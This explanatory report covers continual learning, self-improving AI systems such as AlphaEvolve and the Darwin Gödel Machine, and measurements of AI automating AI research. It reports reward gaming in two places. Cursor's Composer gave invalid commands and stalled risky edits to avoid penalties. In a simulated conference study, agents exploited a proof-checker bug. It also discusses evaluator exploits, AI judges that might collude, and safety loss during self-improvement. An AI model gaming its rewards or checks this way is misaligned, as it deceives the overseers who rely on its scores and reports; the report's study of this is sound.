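Cumulative learning, as Thórisson and his colleagues define it, requires a learner to merge new knowledge with old. Training does this automatically, which is its main advantage, but it also causes models to forget earlier knowledge.

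### Why new training can damage old abilities

To see the problem in a tiny model, suppose it predicts how many days a building firm has to pay an invoice by adding one weight for the material and another if the invoice is large. The weights are 10 for timber, 0 for steel and 20 for a large invoice, so the model predicts 30 days for a large timber invoice, which is correct.

The developers now train it only on large steel invoices, which are due in 60 days. It first predicts 0 + 20 = 20 days, which is 40 too low. Training splits the correction equally between the two weights that produced the answer, so the weight for "steel" rises to 20 and the weight for "large" to 40. The prediction for large steel invoices is now correct. But the prediction for large timber invoices has risen from 30 days to 10 + 40 = 50, although nothing about timber has changed.

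Setting steel to 40 and leaving large at 20 would have made both predictions right, but training on the steel invoices did not favor this solution. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them affect many different tasks, so similar conflicts can occur throughout the network.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this effect to experiments with neural networks in 1989. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy, each of which would work on the tiny model:

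- **Replay** mixes old examples into the new training. If the developers included some timber invoices, the algorithm would have to find weights that suited both materials.
- **Regularisation** makes important weights harder to change. If the weight for large invoices stayed at 20, steel would have to rise to 40. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, published in 2017, works roughly like this.
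- **Dynamic architectures** add capacity for new skills. The developers could add a weight of 40 that applied only to large steel invoices.

Replay requires old data and more computation, protecting weights leaves less room for learning, and adding capacity makes the model bigger.

Brains seem to avoid the problem partly by learning at two speeds. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI by treating a model as a set of learning processes nested inside one another. Some parts change quickly to handle the immediate context, others change slowly to capture lasting patterns, and the deepest hardly change. A prototype called Hope predicted text better than several existing designs and beat some of them at finding facts hidden in long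 documents. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thinks that this approach can reduce interference with earlier learning, but that Google's results do not solve forgetting.

How much a model forgets also depends on what it trains on. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model forgot less when it trained on its own attempts at a new task than when it copied a teacher's answers. This is probably because its own attempts are already close to what it would normally write, so its weights need to change less. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a related method to teach one model several skills in sequence without any loss of performance. They had to supply expert demonstrations, though, so the model wasn't learning from its own experience. A model can therefore learn a few skills without forgetting, but that is far short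 of learning from years of varied work.

### A model that writes its own training data

Students often learn more from making notes than from rereading a textbook. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested whether something similar was true of language models. Their method, SEAL, has four steps:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
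2. The researchers train the model on the passage and the list, which changes a small set of added weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers find which of the model's lists led to the most correct answers, and train the model to write more lists like those.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and ran the whole procedure twice. Each round used 50 passages, with five lists for each passage and three trial updates for each list. That made 750 updates, which took about six hours on two powerful chips. The researchers then tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together:

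| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own lists, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own lists, after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, but the lists helped a lot, probably because they presented the same facts in different ways. After two rounds, the small model's lists were slightly more useful than GPT-4.1's.

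However, changing the instructions had an even larger effect than the reward training. When the researchers asked the model, before any reward training, to rewrite each passage in a few different ways instead of listing what followed from it, accuracy was 49.4%. Reward training then raised this to 55.6%.

Getting better at writing training material is a form of learning to learn, so it bears on whether self-improvement speeds up. With the original instructions, the first round of reward training added 4.0 percentage points and the second added 3.3. With the rewriting instructions, the gains were 5.9 and 0.3. Only one of the five sets of instructions the researchers tried produced a larger gain in the second round (5.9 points, after 5.5 in the first). They also report diminishing returns from further rounds. The model's improvement mostly slowed down, though one small model is weak evidence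 about AI in general.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested forgetting. They gave the model eight passages one at a time, only a few minutes' reading for a person. After each passage, they updated the model and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell but never collapsed. They had not tried to prevent this. A follow-up, *STABLE* (2025), adds a gate that checks each update for damage before accepting it.

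SEAL also needs a set of questions with known answers for every passage. The model that pays the suppliers would not have such a set for each new invoice. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the text is still in its context.

### Context against weight updates

A model that learns from its own experience has to learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared two ways of learning from attempts. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, a series of related tasks in each of four environments. The model first made 16 attempts at each new task. Only these counted towards its score, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. It then learned from these attempts and further ones at the same task before moving on.

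One version of the agent kept transcripts of its successful attempts in its context until the space ran out. Another updated a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning, which made its better attempts more likely in future. A third did both. The researchers repeated the experiment with the tasks in five different orders and found these average success rates:

| Environment | No learning | Weights | Context | Both |
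|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixing faults in a code library (22 tasks) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Organising files and using apps (21 tasks) | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Taking measurements in a simulated laboratory (22 tasks) | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries (44 tasks) | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| **Average of the four** | **28.8%** | **37.0%** | **49.4%** | **51.6%** |

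Context worked far better than weight updates in three environments and about equally well in the fourth, the database environment. A transcript can immediately show an agent where the thermometer is or which command opens a file, whereas reinforcement learning changes its behaviour gradually. The database environment had twice as many tasks as the others, so weight updates may catch up over a longer series of tasks, but one environment is not enough to tell.

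The transcripts also had a drawback. On the database tasks, the agent increasingly submitted its answer without first running a query to test it. In the last task of one series, it skipped this check in all 16 attempts. Adding weight updates largely restored the habit. Context may therefore be better for passing on facts about an environment, and weight updates may be better for good habits. But using both was only 2.2 points better on average than using context alone.

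The training method also mattered. The researchers tried replacing reinforcement learning with the method from "Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation", which had done well at preventing forgetting. The agent then averaged 27.1% without transcripts, slightly lower than with no learning.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. When agents faced a series of scenarios designed to be difficult for them, weight updates carried over to new scenarios better than context did, with less forgetting. The system stored past attempts and trained on them repeatedly, which was essential for learning from few examples. Neither approach is always better, and neither experiment shows what happens over months of work, when a context would fill up many times over.

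*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that raised its mathematics score by editing them, without any training. The edits were meant to fix the many answers that ran out of space. On one question, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. The edits made such failures less common, so the result looks more like correcting a fault in how the model answers than adding knowledge.

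The Rio Times reports that the model also withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions. Two of the three smaller models that Fan and colleagues tried broke themselves, and the smallest made no edits.

### Whether leading models learn while in use

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced any general-purpose model whose weights change while people use it. The closest large-scale case is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trained the model on its users' reactions.

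Each cycle took about five hours. Cursor collected billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from people using the current version and turned their reactions into rewards. It then adjusted the model's weights, ran a set of automatic tests and released the new version if it was not noticeably worse. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%.

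These gains are modest, but they came from real work instead of a benchmark, and each version could build on the last. Composer also learned some bad habits. Cursor at first ignored attempts in which Composer gave an invalid command, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer learned to give invalid commands when a task was likely to go badly, because this avoided a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards, so Composer's learning was not fully autonomous.

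It is unclear whether Cursor still trains Composer in this way. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When a company goes back to an earlier model to build a new version, what the previous version learned from users is lost unless the company passes it on through new training.

Other groups want to make this kind of learning routine. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes using experience from deployment to update models on the developer's servers. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram describes its models as "always training".

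*In-Cell Learning* (2026), however, argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification, because every benchmark result, safety review and customer's test applies to one exact set of weights. Cursor could run automatic tests every five hours, but people checking for dangerous behaviour would need much longer, and the model in use would have changed before they finished.

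### The dispute over learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to build tools for his podcast with language models before writing *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argued that large companies were slow to use AI because it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of the models, not because managers were too cautious, as many people thought. He attributed this difficulty largely to the models' inability to learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that every job involves a hundred small tasks a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge. Because these tasks vary from person to person and from day to day, he argued, no fixed set of skills could automate even one job.

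By 2026 Dwarkesh was also criticising the way AI companies waste computing power. He estimates that they use 30% to 50% of it to serve customers, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He also thinks knowledge has to go into the weights eventually, because compressing it helps a learner to generalise, whereas a context keeps getting longer.

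Some who disagree reply that a model which learns well enough within a session doesn't need to change its weights. Even if its original training was very inefficient, the developer pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is less sceptical than Dwarkesh about the pace of progress. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to get an AI to do something, the problem is solved. A working method can be saved and reused even if the model forgets it. Others expect continual learning to be solved. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer.

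Mirtaheri and colleagues' results support the case for context, at least for a few dozen tasks in one environment. Astra's performance in the ARC-AGI-3 games also supports it.

 

Coding agents are also widely used even though they don't learn in this sense. Jackson and colleagues report that use of coding models has grown 10- to 100-fold, and Dwarkesh treats coding as the exception to his argument.

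Other results support Dwarkesh's view. In the Continual-ARC experiment, notes helped models reuse rules they had already worked out but not learn new ones, while training one model's weights did help it learn new ones. The training in Synapse helped most with questions that connected several events, which suggests that it did more than store separate facts. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-part test modelled on human cognition, because the test did not count what a model keeps in its context.

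Frequent retraining is a partial answer. It works for lessons that many users share, such as which kinds of edits programmers dislike, but less well for the habits of one building firm's supplier. Cursor needed billions of tokens for each update, whereas a new clerk could learn about the merged deliveries from a single remark. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but these would have much less data to learn from.

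A long context and good notes therefore often seem to be enough for jobs that last hours or days in a familiar setting. Dwarkesh's argument is stronger for jobs in which people improve over months, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test it on such jobs.

Dwarkesh's forecasts have held up fairly well so far. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The satisfying solution Douglas expected in 2026 has not appeared, with less than a month of the year left, unless better use of context counts as one.

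Dwarkesh also expects gradual progress, so he doubts that the first company to make headway will see runaway gains. In the longer run, though, he thinks people underestimate AGI, because billions of copies could merge everything they learned. A clerk can only tell her colleagues what she knows, and they have to learn it themselves. But merging would have to overcome the same interference that causes forgetting. If one copy of the tiny invoice model learned about steel and another about cement, they might change the weight for large invoices differently, and averaging the two weights could leave both predictions wrong.

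## Programs that improve AI code: AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Fixed weights do not rule out recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes to it and compare each with a way in which humans became more capable:

| Route | What improves | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | The code and designs of AI systems and their chips | Biological evolution |
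| Memetic | Reusable knowledge and data, such as proofs, software tools, notes and training examples | Culture, including textbooks and encyclopedias |
| Cooperative | The division of labour among specialised agents | Specialised trades |

Human genes change slowly, so in recent history people have become more capable mainly through culture and specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. AI systems can change their code quickly, so changes to code may matter far more for them than genetic changes have for people in recent history. It is harder to judge how much AI systems can gain from cooperation. Today's groups of agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and they gain mostly by working in parallel.

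Cumulative learning belongs mainly to the memetic route, which some people call continual learning in the widest sense. This route is broader than cumulative learning as Thórisson and colleagues define it, because it includes any saved result that spares someone future effort, even if nobody merges it with anything else. AlphaZero improved this way, learning from its own games while its design stayed the same.

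AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine combine cumulative learning with improving AI. Both build up a store of earlier programs, and the stored code can make AI systems better.

### The Gödel machine: no change without proof

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed one that starts with two parts, one that works on the machine's task and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher begins with axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment and how to score success. It looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would give a higher expected score than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new code can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

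If the machine leaves its program alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that it would not do better by waiting. The machine can even change its goal, but only if it can prove the change is better according to the old goal.

Some rewrites would be easy to prove useful. For example, a machine that will run for years would clearly benefit from a new version of a routine that runs twice as fast and takes a moment to install. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power might have to ignore some good rewrites because it couldn't prove they were useful.

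The practical difficulty is greater for today's AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the language model's training and on the task, and a tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to prove from axioms that the tool will help, but an engineer could find out in an afternoon by trying it.

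### AlphaEvolve: keeping what scores well

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies on this kind of trial. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
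2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with other earlier programs and their scores.
3. The language model, one of Google's Gemini models, proposes changes.
4. The evaluator tests the changed program, often starting with easy tests to weed out failures cheaply.
5. The promising programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that proves useful later.

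One of AlphaEvolve's first practical successes was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A poor assignment can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so that it can't take another job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine this score:

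Score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job would use half the processing capacity and half the memory on one machine. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine it would use 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory, so the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher, which keeps either resource from running out long before the other. Google tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, then adopted it everywhere. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

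AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini. Training involves multiplying huge tables of numbers, which chips do in smaller blocks. Experts had designed a rule for choosing the block sizes, and AlphaEvolve found one that made an important routine 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while such work had taken engineers months.

Because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this is a small case of recursive self-improvement. It fits the broad definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), which includes cases where people still do almost all the work.

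If every round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at three months a round. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that an improvement takes months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve. Further rounds might also save less, since a routine can't run faster than its chip allows.

Some evidence suggests that gains level off within a single search. On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a series of search programs, each starting from the best solution so far. The early programs made large gains from a crude start, while the later ones specialised in fine-tuning solutions already close to the best possible. AlphaEvolve still beat the best known solution on about 20% of more than 50 problems. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement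 in 56 years.

Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Klarna's gain is far more than 1%, but it was a single gain on a different model. To find out whether the loop is speeding up, researchers would have to measure how much each version of AlphaEvolve contributes to the next, and Google does not appear to have published such measurements.

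The language model's weights do not change during a run, so *DeltaEvolve* (2026) investigated how its proposals improve. The model did about as well when the researchers hid the scores, but its performance collapsed when they left the scores visible and showed it earlier programs chosen at random. *DeltaEvolve* concludes that the model learns from the good examples in its context. AlphaEvolve therefore resembles Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents, which received transcripts of their own successful attempts. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini model on AlphaEvolve's results, which would put some of what the system has found into the weights.

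### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits itself

People choose which programs AlphaEvolve works on. The Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own code, and it replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
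2. The parent's language model reads the records of its past test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough it tries more, up to 200 in one of the experiments.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks that guided the search. Its score on the full benchmark was lower, probably because the search had partly selected an agent that happened to suit the smaller set.

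The improvements were ones a good human engineer might make. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace a particular piece of text, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
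|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Each new agent builds on the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Each new agent builds on the latest one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the agent making the changes never improved, but the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so most of the full system's 30-point gain did not require self-improvement. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. These extra gains are unlikely to be luck, because scores varied little across three runs of the full system on Polyglot (standard deviation 2.3 points).

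More direct evidence also suggests that the agents became better at modifying agents. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. This supports the idea that accumulating improvements makes a system better at improving AI, although the evidence covers only the code around a model.

The archive mattered even more, because without it a bad change damaged every later agent and almost all the gain disappeared. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that always built on the best agent so far would have abandoned both. The archive also preserves every working version, whereas training a neural network can overwrite what it learned before.

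Some of the improvements the system accumulated also helped other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot using OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Its new features may mostly have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude did not share.

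Zhang and colleagues describe a continuous increase in performance, not an accelerating one, and leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. When the starting agent made every change, the gains tapered off quickly. Self-improvement therefore delayed the levelling off, but 80 rounds are too few to show that it prevented a plateau. A benchmark score is also a poor measure of exponential growth, because it can't go above 100%.

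### Successors that change how they improve

An agent's own score does not always predict how well its descendants will perform, as the two low-scoring ancestors showed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descent, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

*Hyperagents* (2026) makes a deeper change. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which gets better at coding tests also gets better at rewriting itself. This is plausible because an agent rewrites itself by writing code, but it would not hold for most other work. For example, getting better at paying a building firm's suppliers would not make an agent a better programmer.

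A hyperagent combines two agents in one editable program. The first does the task, and the second modifies the program, including its own instructions for making modifications, so it could change how it decides what to modify next. This comes closer to redesigning the learner than NARS or AERA did. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this approach produced gains in several fields. Those gains are evidence that the approach applies broadly, but they don't establish that each round of improvement made the next one faster.

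The systems differ in how much of themselves they can change, but all of them keep something fixed during a run:

| System | What accumulates | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs with their scores, and sometimes better instructions for the language model | The model's weights, the evaluator and the goal |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Working versions of the agent | The model's weights, the benchmark, the goal and the rules for choosing parents |
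| Hyperagents | Versions of the agent, including its method of changing itself | The model's weights, the tests, the goal and the search through an archive |

A fixed model limits how far the rest of the system can improve. Developers can replace it with a stronger one, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models. But the speed of the whole loop then depends on how quickly companies can produce new models and how much of that work AI does.

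### The evaluation problem

A fixed evaluator creates a different limit, because these systems get better only at what it measures. Suppose the building firm asks an AI to improve the course that trains new clerks, and scores each version by how many invoices the clerks handle in an hour. The highest-scoring course might teach them to approve every invoice without reading it. The firm could also score accuracy, but it would struggle to measure whether a clerk knows when to phone a supplier.

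Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. Even where automatic scoring is possible, building a good evaluator can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

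Genewein and colleagues consider this "evaluation problem" one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. As systems improve, they quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, and new tests have to measure abilities that people may not have. A system under strong pressure to raise its score may also find errors in the evaluator. In one study they describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

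If the evaluator doesn't measure safety, self-improvement could also make a system less safe while its score rises. Zhang and colleagues warn that this problem could grow from one generation of agents to the next. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change so that people could review it.

One possible remedy is to have AI create the tests. One system could set problems for another, or two systems could compete, so that the test gets harder as they improve. This works well for games, where the rules determine who has won, but nobody yet knows how to build a manageable set of such contests that measures general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that the agents aren't trying to raise the same score in every round.

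Another option is to set an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress, that has no maximum score. But feedback would be rare and slow. If confirming a discovery took a year, the loop would have to wait a year for a reliable score, however fast the AI could think.

AI could also do some of the judging. Novikov and colleagues propose that language models assess broad ideas before the system turns them into code that a computer can test. The researchers in the conference study thought the objecting agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a person. But AI judges might collude or be talked into accepting bad work, so someone would have to test them too. Paul Christiano's "iterated amplification" instead breaks a hard task into easier parts that weaker systems can handle.

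Proof may still be possible for the most important parts of a system. Software engineers can already prove that some programs meet a precise specification, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI agents could use such methods to repair their own critical components safely. These agents would have to prove much less than a Gödel machine does. For example, an agent that pays suppliers might prove that its new code never pays the same invoice twice, without proving that the code makes it better at its job. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility of a part that the system cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and could stop it.

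## How much AI research AI systems now do

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on language models that companies have to improve separately. AI agents now do part of that work, and in late 2026 two organisations published estimates of their share. OpenAI counted the research tasks its agents finish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured the length of tasks an agent can manage and investigated how much faster AI has made progress at Anthropic.

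### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents throughout the day. To measure how often the agents succeed, the company has another AI agent review the session records, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the first agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes sessions whose outcome is unclear (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, September 2026).

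According to the November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered even more than the length. These success rates come from OpenAI and from a summary of its report by the technology site iXBT (2026):

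| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

All of these figures are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A researcher who expects an agent to fail at a task may do it herself, so it isn't counted. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what people delegate, the news site Infobae (2026) reported. For example, suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 26% to 50%, although the agents haven't improved. If researchers instead respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks, the overall rate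 could understate the improvement.

OpenAI's usage figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, but that includes any time they spent running without making progress.

A survey of 101 staff comes closer to measuring the agents' value. To keep the agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size, which is doubtful, and that the staff could judge the trade accurately.

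### Why a share of tasks is not a speed-up

Take 100 tasks that each need three hours of a person's time, 300 hours in all, and suppose that nobody can start one until the last is finished. If agents completed 46 of them instantly, the other 54 would still take 162 hours. The whole project would go at most 300/162, or about 1.85, times as fast. In general, if agents do a share *s* of equal, sequential tasks in no time:

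Maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

This is an illustration of the arithmetic, not an estimate of OpenAI's gain. Real tasks differ in length, agents take time, and someone has to check what they produce. If a person spent half an hour explaining each of the 100 tasks to an agent and checking the result, the total would be 212 hours and the speed-up only 1.4.

Other factors raise the real gain. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once, which means much of the work runs in parallel. Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, and they do jobs that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

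Those extra jobs may not be worth much, though. METR (2026) describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken her far longer without AI, but it isn't very important to her project. METR therefore asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, not just its speed, and the median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

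In this formula, the work left for people limits the speed-up. Raising the automated share from 46% to 73% halves that work, which doubles the maximum speed-up to 3.7, and each further halving doubles it again. If people still had to write most of the code, an improvement in monitoring, where agents already do well, would speed up research less than the gain in percentage points might suggest.

### How METR measures a time horizon

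METR gives every model the same tasks, so its results do not depend on what researchers decide to delegate. It described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

1. People with the right expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
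4. The time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of one-hour tasks, 60% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 11 hours. The model might finish a task of that length in a few minutes, but no one could rely on it to succeed. For a success rate of 80%, the horizon would be only about three and a half hours.

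In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites earlier METR estimates of four to seven months per doubling and uses them to calibrate a model of growth.

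A shrinking doubling time is consistent with faster-than-exponential growth, but it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because METR has changed its tasks and AI companies have spent far more on computing power over the same years.

Estimates of long horizons are also very uncertain. METR could only place Claude Opus 4.6's horizon between 5 and 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Once a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on the few long ones. If only ten tasks take people more than a day, success or failure on a single task changes the success rate for that group by ten percentage points.

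More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. If three people each did 100 tasks of 27 hours, METR would pay for 8,100 hours of skilled work, about four years of one person's time. Much long work also has no answer that a program can check. METR's November tests included some work of this kind, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

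In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons of this kind with records of real work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Benchmark scores would have predicted horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who may be new to the particular problem, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. This might be enough to explain the difference at 50% success, where OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. At 80% success the gap is over 30-fold, so there must be another cause. Naam had already allowed for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. The most likely explanation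 is that agents fail at some short real tasks for reasons that benchmarks don't capture, which matters a lot to anyone hoping to let them work unsupervised.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite both figures as signs of rapid automation, but neither measures how much faster the models improve.

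Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure this directly. They interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for other uncertainties, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

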